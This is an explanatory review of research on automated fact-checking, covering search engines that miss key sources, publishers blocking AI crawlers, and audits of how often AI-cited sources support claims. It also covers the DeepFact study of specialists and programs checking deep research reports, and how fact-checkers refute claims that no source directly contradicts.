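A web search can miss most of the sources that a professional fact-checker would use. Singh, Das and colleagues (2021) pasted claims that PolitiFact had checked word for word into Bing and compared up to 50 results for each with the sources PolitiFact had used (*The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking*). On average, fewer than 10 percent of the websites that PolitiFact cited appeared in Bing's results. Google Docs was PolitiFact's fifth most cited site but the 16,752nd most common in Bing's results. The Congressional Budget Office was 12th for PolitiFact and 1,196th for Bing.

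Even so, search may fail for fewer than 90 percent of claims, because another website may report the same fact. Pasting in the whole claim is also a crude way to search, and programs such as SAFE write several queries of their own. But Singh and colleagues also report, without giving a number, that the results for many claims lacked high-quality sources such as reputable news outlets and scientific venues.

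One example is a claim by the television host Nancy Grace that premeditation, in murder cases like that of the athlete Oscar Pistorius, can be formed "in the twinkling of an eye". Pistorius was on trial in South Africa, but the best results from Bing were a news show transcript and a reader's comment that both described American law. PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly false" and cited a South African law firm's page about a High Court ruling. Bing did not return that page, and a program that saw only Bing's results could easily have called the claim true.

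Singh and colleagues list five things that make a claim hard to check: ambiguous wording, good sources that rank too low in search results, sources that a program can't open or read, unreliable sources, and evidence that requires difficult reasoning. A better language model can help with the wording and reasoning, but it still can't use a source whose text it doesn't receive.

### Paywalls and unreadable pages

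Singh and colleagues also sampled 400 of PolitiFact's sources and judged that a program would have difficulty with 165 of them, or 41 percent. The reasons included data in tables (28 sources), inaccessible pages (21), audio or video (15) and PDFs (12). Only 11 sources, or 2.8 percent, were behind a paywall.

Today's models read tables and PDFs much better than the programs of 2021, so some of these obstacles have shrunk. Paywalls remain an obstacle, and the figure of 2.8 percent is probably too low for other fields. PolitiFact relies heavily on government pages and social media, which are usually free, while many scientific journals charge for access. A free abstract might confirm that 412 adults took part in Hartmann's velotrine trial, but the checker might need the full article to learn how many dropped out.

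### Publishers that block AI crawlers

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically, for example to build a search index or collect training text for a language model. Since 1994, website owners have been able to give crawlers instructions in a text file called robots.txt. Suppose Hartmann's journal wants to keep its articles out of OpenAI's training data but still appear in ChatGPT's search results. Its file could contain these lines:

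```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot collects text that OpenAI may use for training, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search. The slash stands for the whole site. The file is a request, which a crawler can ignore, so some sites also use active blocking, in which the server refuses to send pages to a visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. The site's owner may not have chosen this, because the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites since July 2025, according to InfoCom's *Εκπαίδευση AI* (2026).

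Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the rules about 63 AI crawlers in the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. They started with 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates the accuracy and bias of media outlets.

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
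|---|---|---|
| Sites with a valid robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
| Share that bar at least one AI crawler from the whole site | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |

Archived copies of the files show that the gap has grown. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23 percent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler. The share reached 50 percent by January 2024 and nearly 60 percent by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose only from 4.6 to 9.2 percent.

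In May 2025, 45 percent of the reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the misinformation sites. This gap could change what a checker finds. If 100 reputable sites refuted a false story and 100 misinformation sites repeated it, a program that faced these rules and obeyed them could open 55 of the refutations and at least 95 of the repetitions.

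However, the robots.txt files may exaggerate the difference in actual access between reputable and misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested active blocking by sending requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About 25 percent of each group blocked ClaudeBot, while 18 percent of the reputable sites and 10 percent of the misinformation sites blocked Anthropic-AI. The researchers did not test whether real crawlers obey robots.txt, and they could not see which sites AI companies use for training.

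### Why a training block need not block live search

For a program that checks claims by searching the web, the pages it can open now matter more than the pages in its training data. OpenAI describes the settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot as independent. If a site bars OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT's search answers will not show the site's content but may still link to it. According to OpenAI's documentation, "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person has asked for the page. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that until December 2025 the documentation indicated that ChatGPT-User would follow those rules.

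Google ties training and live use together more closely. A site can use a setting called Google-Extended to keep its pages out of the training of future Gemini models, but this also stops the Gemini app from using those pages as evidence when it answers a question. The setting doesn't affect ordinary Google Search, so a checker like SAFE, which works from Google's search results, could still find a page that the Gemini app can't use.

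This link may soon affect more sites. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a single robots.txt rule, drafted by an Anthropic employee, that refuses AI training. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports that Google plans to treat this rule as a Google-Extended block unless the site specifies otherwise. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that a publisher who only wants to refuse training could lose its citations in Gemini. Microsoft will offer a separate setting for live answers.

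In two counts from 2026, publishers blocked training crawlers more often than search crawlers. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies* examined the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers in July and found that 39 fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, while 16 fully blocked its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. FT Strategies, which advises publishers, chose the 70 to show a range of practices, so they aren't a representative sample. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers about 500 publishers, of which 38 percent block GPTBot and 20 percent block OAI-SearchBot.

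The rates are higher among the largest news sites. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports an analysis by the PR company Buzzstream of almost 100 top news sites in Britain and the United States. Of these sites, 79 percent blocked at least one training crawler and 71 percent blocked at least one crawler used for live search or retrieval. The 71 percent includes any site that blocks even one of four live crawlers, so a given checker may be barred from fewer sites than that. Of the 50 biggest sites, 32 allowed Perplexity's live crawler and 24 allowed ChatGPT's. The BBC and the Associated Press blocked every AI crawler in the analysis, while the Drudge Report and Politico allowed them all.

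Blocking is much less common outside the news. Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, found that 12.7 percent of 11,100 popular sites had a rule against a named AI crawler. Blocks are therefore a bigger obstacle to checking a claim about this week's events than to checking most claims about, say, a phone's battery life.

Conventional search engines can still access most news sites. All 70 publishers in the FT Strategies sample leave at least part of their sites open to Google's search crawler, and only 1.2 percent of publishers in the IPTC count block Bing's. A checker that uses a conventional search engine can therefore often see a headline and a short extract even if it can't open the article. That much may be enough to confirm who won an election, but it's unlikely to show how a reporter arrived at a disputed figure.

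### Licensing deals

A publisher can block a company's crawler and still supply its articles to that company under contract, for example through a private feed. The Spanish newspaper *El País* blocks PerplexityBot, although its owner has a partnership with Perplexity. FT Strategies counted 30 publicly known relationships between publishers and AI or AI search companies. They include OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, *TIME* and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*.

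These deals restore only some access. A contract may cover training but not live answers, or recent articles but not the archive. It also normally gives access only to the company that signed it, so two AI systems may reach different verdicts on the same claim because only one is licensed to read the decisive article. Readers may not be able to find out why the verdicts differ, since the terms are often confidential.

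### Missing records, other languages and vanished pages

Some sources are hard to find even though nobody has blocked them. In their audit of PubMed Central, Topaz and colleagues could not verify 23 percent of references by an identifier, so a program has no permanent link from those references to the works. Search engines also miss much of the "deep web", which includes pages that a database creates only when someone fills in a form. The website of the clerk of the House of Representatives, which records how members voted, was PolitiFact's 31st most cited site but ranked 33,600th in Bing's results. An AI agent that can operate a web browser might search such a site directly, but it first has to identify the site.

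A search in English for a claim about a Brazilian town council may miss the local newspaper because it is in Portuguese, and the checker may then treat the claim as unsupported. Crawler rules also differ between countries. Thunderbit, another web-scraping company, checked the robots.txt files of the world's 10,000 most popular sites and found that 88 percent of German news sites and 80 percent of French ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with none of the Russian ones. These percentages are uncertain, since such a list probably contains few news sites from any one country. If they are roughly right, an AI system checking a claim about European politics could open Russian news sites more easily than German ones. The comparison by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues can't settle this, because Media Bias/Fact Check focuses on English-language outlets.

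Pages also disappear. PolitiFact's most cited sites include thomas.loc.gov, the Library of Congress's website for legislation until Congress.gov replaced it. A checker can often use the Internet Archive's copies of old pages instead. But about 11 percent of the publishers in the IPTC count block one of the Archive's crawlers, so if they later delete or change an article, the Archive may not have a copy of the original.

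### What happens when people search for a false story

A failed search may do more harm than leaving a claim unchecked. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with American participants between late 2019 and late 2021. The researchers selected popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated each article, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer. Participants then judged whether the article's central claim was true, with or without instructions to search online first.

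In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles:

| Experiment | Change in share rating false articles true | Change in share rating true articles true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One group searched, another did not | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. The same people judged before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
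| 4. As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. As in 1, with software recording the searches | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first experiment, the rise of 5.7 percentage points was a 19 percent increase in belief in false articles. In the second, 17.6 percent of the people who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly rated it true changed theirs to "false". Waiting several months did not remove the effect, even though fact-checkers had had time to publish corrections.

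Searching also increased belief in true articles, especially those from low-quality sites, so its overall value depends on how many of the stories people look up are false.

Aslett and colleagues suspect the cause is "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds few reliable pages and fills the results with unreliable ones. In the fifth experiment, 38 percent of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site in the first ten Google results, compared with 15 percent for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10 percent unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This doesn't prove that the unreliable sites changed people's minds, because participants chose their own search terms, and those who saw unreliable sites may have differed in other ways.

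The wording of a search mattered. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 percent of their searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches for "engineered famine," 63 percent returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

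The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments.

An AI checker can run into the same data voids, especially if it uses the claim as its search query, as the simplest systems do. AI-written pages may make the voids worse. A developer can reduce the risk by making the checker search with neutral words ("famine risk lockdowns" instead of "engineered famine") and by giving it ratings of news sites, such as the NewsGuard scores that the researchers used to identify unreliable sites.

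However, the effect was measured in people, and its size can't be transferred to software. A language model may even err in the opposite direction. In tests by Yao and colleagues, search made GPT-4o worse at recognising true claims. Aslett's participants also had an advantage over an AI checker because they used ordinary web browsers, and a site that blocks AI crawlers will usually still open for a human reader.

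## Experiments on cited answers and synthesized research reports

When an AI system cites sources for its answer, a checker can read those sources without having to search for them. A language model can do most of the reading, and several teams have used one to measure how often sources support the claims they are cited for.

### Support checks on medical answers

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a program developed at Stanford that checks the references language models give for medical answers. Its developers based their questions on the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors, and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where many laypeople ask questions. The program splits each answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare every statement with the answer's sources. A statement counts as supported if any of those sources supports it,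 so a model gets credit even when it attaches the wrong reference to a sentence. An answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements are supported.

The developers tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The best model was a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering, but up to 30 percent of its statements had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The other four models often gave web addresses that did not work, and only about 10 percent of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported.

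Based on these figures, unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. If they occurred at random, an answer with three statements would be fully supported only 34 percent of the time (0.7³), and longer answers would be fully supported even less often. But more than half of GPT-4's answers were fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

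Some errors were subtle. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. Someone who only glanced at the page would have seen that it was about defibrillators and missed the error.

GPT-4 with search did worst on the Reddit questions, where its sources fully supported only 30 percent of its answers. Such questions may have no clear answer and often require information from several areas of medicine. The people who ask them are also less able than doctors to notice when a source doesn't support an answer.

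To test GPT-4 as a judge, the developers had doctors review hundreds of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a program can do routine checks of whether a source supports a statement, but the comparison somewhat favors GPT-4. A consensus leaves out some of the mistakes that individual doctors make, so it is easier to agree with than a single doctor.

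### Citations in deep research reports

A deep research report is a long cited report that an AI agent writes after many searches. *Cited but Not Verified* had 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write such reports on questions from a set of 130. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the cited page supported the sentence that cited it only 39 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model.

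When models searched more, their sources supported fewer of their cited claims. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as web searches, its sources supported 79 percent of its cited claims. With 150 calls, they supported 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The paper attributes the decline to information overload, since a model that reads more pages has more chances to confuse them.

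The scoring method may explain part of the decline. It compares a sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that combines two sources can fail against both, even if they support it together. If longer searches produce more such sentences, the score will fall even when the sentences are accurate. Some of the 83 percent of GPT-5.4's claims that failed after 150 calls may therefore be true. The verdicts also came from a language model, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of them.

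Other audits give quite different figures. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found that 40 to 80 percent of citations were accurate, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites an earlier benchmark with a range of 78 to 94 percent. The audits used different questions, systems and judges, and the judges are imperfect. In *DeepTRACE*, the language model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. No single percentage describes deep research reports in general, but all these audits found a substantial number of citations that don't support their sentences.

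Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where these errors arise. They studied three open-source systems that each divide the work between several AI agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report, and each can distort what it receives. For each of 20 questions, Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences per agent and compared them with the text the agent had worked from.

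Searchers that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in about 1 to 15 percent of sentences. The searcher in Nvidia's AI-Q also writes summaries that combine all the documents found for a query, and 62 percent of the sentences in these summaries contained mistakes. The systems use different language models, which may account for some of the gap, but the result fits the general pattern that combining sources is much more error-prone than summarising one.

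Many of these mistakes were citation errors rather than false statements. Hirsch and colleagues also counted a sentence as mistaken if the agent had dropped its citation or kept only some of the sources it needed. AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports, but only about 31 percent of its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. A failed support check is therefore a reason to investigate a sentence, not proof that it is false. The breakdown is approximate because the automated labels matched human ones for only 76 percent of a sample of 50 sentences.

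Some citation mistakes are easy to prevent. The researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it excerpts from the original sources instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5 percent without making the reports worse.

### When a supported sentence misleads

A sentence can match its source and still be wrong. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that said some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts. The cited paper attributed this proposal to an earlier work, but that work had used existing language models as judges instead of training special ones. A checker had to open the earlier work to find the cited paper's mistake.

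Other sources are accurate but out of date. A 2011 study found that young and middle-aged adults who took ADHD medication had no higher risk of serious cardiovascular events. According to Huang and colleagues, newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A report that cited only the 2011 study would pass a support check, but a patient considering years of treatment would want to know about the newer studies. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore treats a source's adequacy for the reader's situation as a separate question, which depends on the source's date, study design and participants.

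A report can also mislead by citing only one side of the evidence, a danger that WebGPT's developers foresaw. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gave AI systems debate questions, 54.7 percent of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 94.8 percent of those from Copilot's equivalent presented only one side. This measure is crude, since a single sentence for the other side makes an answer count as balanced, and on some questions the evidence does favour one side.

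Support checks also skip uncited sentences. These often include conclusions drawn from several sources, and those conclusions may matter most to the reader.

### Specialists checking reports alone

In *DeepFact*, a sentence passes only if sources support every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. The checker may use any published literature, including works the report doesn't cite. This is close to checking whether the sentence is true, not just whether sources support it, and Huang and colleagues wanted to know how well specialists can do it.

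They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health, environmental engineering and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. Deep research systems from OpenAI and Google and an open-source system then wrote reports on these questions. From each system, each student chose the report they felt most confident checking, and judged about 40 of its sentences.

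To measure the students' accuracy, Huang and colleagues needed claims already known to be supported or unsupported. They made the unsupported ones by taking real sentences from the reports and introducing errors like those that deep research systems make. In a sentence about antibiotic resistance genes in soil, they changed the frequency from about one gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In another, they swapped the names of two cited studies. They also rewrote a sentence about language learners so that persistence, one of several factors associated with better listening scores, became the primary factor. This method requires little expertise, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong.

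For the supported claims, the researchers chose sentences that had a citation and made a narrow factual point, such as reporting a statistic. A language model compared each sentence with its source, and then a person did the same. The researchers planned one supported claim for every four unsupported ones. The final test set has 143 hidden claims, of which 120 are altered sentences. The students knew that some test claims were hidden and that full payment depended on passing. When they later saw the hidden claims and the answers, they agreed with 99.3 percent of the answers.

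Working alone, the students judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8 percent), although they reported high confidence. Anyone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent. Only 23 of the claims were genuine, so at least 33 of the students' 56 errors were approvals of altered sentences. Their score mostly reflects how often they missed planted errors and is weak evidence about how often specialists reject true claims.

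An earlier pilot suggests why the task was so hard. Checking one difficult claim could take hours because the evidence was scattered across technical papers, and checkers became less attentive as they worked through a long report. Expertise mattered even within language model research, where someone who studied training by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate when checking a report on retrieval.

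### Specialists auditing a program's verdicts

Huang and colleagues then had the students review verdicts from AI programs instead of judging claims from scratch. If a program's verdict differed from the current label of a claim, the program had to submit evidence with its verdict. The student compared this evidence with the reasons for the existing label and changed the label only if the program's case was stronger. The researchers warned the students that both they and the program could be wrong.

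There were three such rounds, each with a better program. The first used SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent running on GPT-4.1. The second used DeepFact-Eval, a checker the researchers had built, also running on GPT-4.1. The third used DeepFact-Eval with the stronger model GPT-5. The students' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 61 percent to 80, then to about 86, and finally to 90.9.

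The published percentages for the first round can be converted into numbers of claims:

| Before the audit | Hidden claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Student and program both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the program right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the student right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students ended up with 115 correct labels, compared with 87 in their own work and 104 in the program's. They usually rejected the program's verdict when it was wrong and they were right, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had misjudged. A basic weakness of the procedure is that only a disagreement leads to a review, so if the student and the program make the same mistake, nobody looks at the claim again until a different program challenges it.

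Some of the gain may have come from students catching their own mistakes when they rechecked doubtful claims. The experiment had no comparison group that rechecked such claims without seeing an AI verdict. Still, students would have needed a way to know which claims to recheck, and the programs' objections provided it.

The researchers also had programs audit one another's verdicts, which made the verdicts more accurate in every pairing. It made little difference whether the stronger program audited the weaker one or the reverse, which suggests that an auditor's accuracy depends more on the available evidence than on its skill in weighing that evidence.

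### Why search extracts aren't enough

Huang and colleagues also compared automated checkers on all 621 claims in the test set. SAFE and FIRE, which judge atomic claims from Google results, did badly. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that the team adapted for checking, did better, and DeepFact-Eval did best. All the programs in this table ran on GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Unsupported claims wrongly approved | Cost per claim |
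|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | about 41% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 76% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | about 43% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 24% | $1.16 |

The column for wrongly approved claims is calculated from the other published figures. About 60 percent of the test claims were supported, so a program that approved every claim would have done slightly better than either SAFE or FIRE.

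SAFE uses the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. This works if some page states the fact in a sentence, as many pages do for Marie Curie's birthplace, but usually no page does so for a synthesized claim. For example, one report included the claim that exact-match scoring, which compares an AI system's answer with a reference answer, becomes less suitable as answers get longer. DeepFact-Eval confirmed this by combining evidence from papers that use the method for short answers with evidence from others in which similar measures correlated poorly with human judgments of long answers. A checker that has only extracts finds no conclusive evidence for such a claim and tends to answer "not supported".

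Long sentences also give these programs more opportunities to fail. Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if the checker approved every atomic claim in it, a reasonable rule that compounds errors. If a checker approves each true claim with a probability of 0.8, it approves a sentence containing four of them only 41 percent of the time, which is also SAFE's rate for supported sentences. SAFE may therefore be much more accurate on individual facts than the table suggests.

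GPT-Researcher reads more but has the opposite problem. It approved nearly every supported claim but also about three-quarters of the unsupported ones, because it tended to accept a page on the right topic as support. A larger search budget raised the price to $0.28 per claim and did not improve accuracy.

DeepFact-Eval is designed to avoid both problems. It reads the whole report to interpret the claim, writes up to five search queries, and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more before giving its verdict. This takes about 517,000 tokens of input per claim, several times the length of a typical novel. The version that uses fewer tokens checks related claims together, so they can share searches and documents.

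The program still misses small details. It approved a sentence that described Natural Questions, a well-known dataset, as requiring several steps of reasoning, although researchers generally treat its questions as single-step. The program had focused on the rest of the sentence, which was correct.

### What it costs to check a report

The costs below are calculated from the published figures. DeepFact-Eval would cost $232 to check a hypothetical report of 200 claims, or $42 if it checked them in groups of ten. At $1.16 when checked individually, a synthesized claim costs roughly 200 times as much to check as a short fact in SAFE's own test, which cost a little over half a cent.

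The cheaper version costs 82 percent less and is seven points less accurate, almost entirely because it approves more unsupported claims. Suppose 54 of the 200 claims are unsupported, or 27 percent, which was the share in the test set before the researchers added altered sentences. The full version would find about 41 of them and the cheaper one about 31. Each would also flag about 17 supported claims. The extra $190 for the full version therefore buys ten more detected errors, at $19 each. That price is low for a report on drug doses but probably too high for one on holiday destinations.

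Human checkers cost much more. Building the benchmark took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. The 944 include 323 computer science claims that the team's own annotators checked. The students earned about $30 an hour on average, so each claim cost about $13. At that rate, checking 200 claims would take 85 hours and cost about $2,500, and senior specialists would charge far more.

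Most of this time went into the initial judgments. On the test set, the students spent 65.5 percent of their hours judging the 621 claims alone. The three audit rounds covered 361, 247 and 182 disputed claims. If the average of 25 minutes applies to the test set, an initial judgment took about 17 minutes, an audit in the first audit round about 9, and an audit in the later rounds about 5. Auditing was faster partly because the students already knew the reports and the evidence, so a newcomer would probably need longer.

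It would be sensible to run the program on every claim and have a specialist audit the ones it flags. In the example above, the full version of DeepFact-Eval flags 58 claims. At nine minutes each, reviewing them takes about nine hours and costs $260, which brings the total to roughly $490. This is a fifth of the price of having specialists check everything, and the specialists in the experiment were not very accurate when they worked alone. However, the program would miss 13 unsupported claims, and no one would review them.

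### Labels that the winner helped to write

The comparison between programs may favor DeepFact-Eval, because two versions of it took part in the audit rounds and helped revise the labels on which it was later scored. Whenever a student accepted a mistaken argument from the program, the mistake was recorded as the correct label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the tendencies of the programs that challenge it, and they plan further expert reviews to correct for this.

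The bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. The correct answers to the hidden claims did not depend on the audits, and the students' accuracy on those claims improved the most when SmolAgents was the challenger. DeepFact-Eval also agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82 percent of those in Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from AI-written answers. DeepFact-Eval had no part in writing either set of labels. But many of these claims are simpler than those in a research report, so these results are only indirect evidence about its accuracy on synthesized claims.

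The researchers argue that the program's true accuracy on these two datasets is about 95 and 93 percent, because many of the labels it disagreed with were faulty. Some clearly were, such as one stating that a gene called CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study supplied as evidence found no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but a rare variant was more frequent among patients than in the comparison group (0.7 versus 0.4 percent). However, their review covered only the cases in which the program and the label disagreed. It could raise the program's score but not lower it, because it left out claims that both got wrong. For Factcheck-Bench, the researchers did the reviewing themselves.

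The finding about specialists rests on a small group, apparently about five students, since each checked three of the 15 reports in the test set. Huang and colleagues preferred students because more senior researchers in their pilot often paid less attention to fine details. Senior researchers may well be more likely to miss a changed number, but they might be better at noticing that a report ignores an important study. More time might also have helped, since some claims take hours to check and the students averaged well under half an hour.

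The 27 percent share of unsupported claims overstates the error rate of deep research reports. The researchers chose claims that were central to a report's argument, and among those they favoured claims that SmolAgents had flagged as doubtful. This made good use of scarce expert time, but it made the sample worse than the average page. The reports also came from 2025 systems, and newer ones may make fewer or different mistakes. The same is true of the checkers, since DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2 percent when it ran on GPT-5.

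DeepFact-Eval can compare a claim only with existing literature. It can't run an experiment or simulate data, so it can't settle a question that the literature doesn't answer. Huang and colleagues consider this limit fundamental, and a better model would not remove it.

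## Field studies and cases of claims that no source yet covers

Professional fact-checkers often have to judge claims that no document contradicts. DeepFact-Eval can only read existing literature, so it would find little evidence to use in these cases. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) studied how fact-checkers handle such claims in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds automated checkers.) They randomly sampled 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes, another American fact-checking site. They read the article on each claim to see how the site had refuted it, and set aside 25 claims that required other skills, such as spotting doctored photos.

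| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's reasoning, or reading of a source, was wrong | 35 | 46.7% |
| Found evidence that contradicts the claim outright | 20 | 26.7% |
| Traced the claim to a source that isn't credible, such as a satirical article | 14 | 18.7% |
| Reported that no trusted evidence supports the claim | 5 | 6.7% |
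| Relied entirely on experts' statements | 1 | 1.3% |

Most automated checkers look for evidence that directly contradicts a claim, but such evidence settled only 20 of the 75 claims. Some of these were easy to check. A transcript of an interviewer asking Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, about the coronavirus is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever had. Others took more work, such as Donald Trump's claim that illegal immigration wasn't on anybody's mind until he raised it when announcing his campaign. A checker has to find the date of the announcement and compare how often people mentioned the subject before and after.

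### Finding out why someone made a claim

One false claim in the study was that "half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". The press would probably have reported this if it had been true, but since it was false, nobody had a reason to write that making the vaccine would not kill sharks. PolitiFact instead found that people believed the claim because they assumed the vaccines used squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. It showed that this assumption was false, which left the claim without support.

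A list of vaccine ingredients doesn't mention sharks, so a checker can use it against the claim about sharks only after learning that the claim depends on squalene. Evidence has what Glockner and colleagues call a "source guarantee" if it is guaranteed either to be the claimant's reason for the claim or to refer to that reason. Fact-checkers needed this guarantee for 49 of the 75 claims (65.3 percent), because they can't expose faulty reasoning or an unreliable source without knowing what the reasoning or source was.

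Another example was a claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was about gas extraction. A news report about a gas protest refutes the claim only if the checker knows that the report and the claim refer to the same event, since the country could have had both protests.

Glockner and colleagues argue that a program given only the text of a claim faces a circular problem. It needs a document about squalene to show that the shark claim is false, but to match the claim with that document, it would first have to identify the claim as a distorted version of the squalene story, and therefore as false. The program can avoid this problem by using the claim's context, such as the original post and its links, or by finding evidence that contradicts the claim outright.

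A fact-checker could also treat the lack of evidence as a sign that a claim is false, but this works only for claims that credible outlets would probably report if they were true. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and credible outlets would report such a claim 95 percent of the time if it were true. If a thorough search finds no report, the probability that the claim is true falls to about 5 percent. For a small local event that the press would cover only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 47 percent.

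Wallat and colleagues pointed out that a language model may answer from memory and then pick a page to cite. In that case, a checker can't use the page to tell where the claim came from, even though the citation seems to guarantee its source.

The study is small, so the share of claims refuted by outright counter-evidence has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if we treat the sample as random. Some claims fit more than one row of the table, although two of the researchers agreed on nine out of ten claims in a pilot. Both websites choose which claims to check and work mainly in English-speaking countries with good official records. Outright counter-evidence may be even rarer where records are poor.

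### Fact-checks that leak into the tests

Once published, a fact-check becomes counter-evidence. A search for the shark claim can now find PolitiFact's verdict, so researchers who pair old claims with later search results may accidentally give a program the answers. Glockner and colleagues call this leaked evidence.

Of the 16 datasets surveyed, six contained no real misinformation, only false claims that people had written or adapted for the dataset, which ensured that counter-evidence existed. In each of the other ten, the evidence either included leaks or was insufficient to justify the verdict, and some had both problems.

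The researchers looked more closely at MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims from fact-checking sites with Google results. An automated search for telltale phrases and web addresses found leaks for 69.7 percent of the dataset's 16,244 false claims. The researchers then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32. Together, these results suggest more than three-quarters of the false claims had leaked evidence. Some leaks came from unlikely places. The evidence for a claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group included a Pinterest page that called the story fake news.

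The leaks had a large effect on a language model that the researchers trained to predict PolitiFact's verdicts. Given only the search results, without the claim itself, the model chose the right verdict for 59 percent of claims with detected leaks and 23 percent of the others. Adding the claim raised the second figure only to 26 percent and left the first unchanged. The model had mostly learned to recognise other people's verdicts, which doesn't help with a new rumour, though Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that it is useful when an old one returns.

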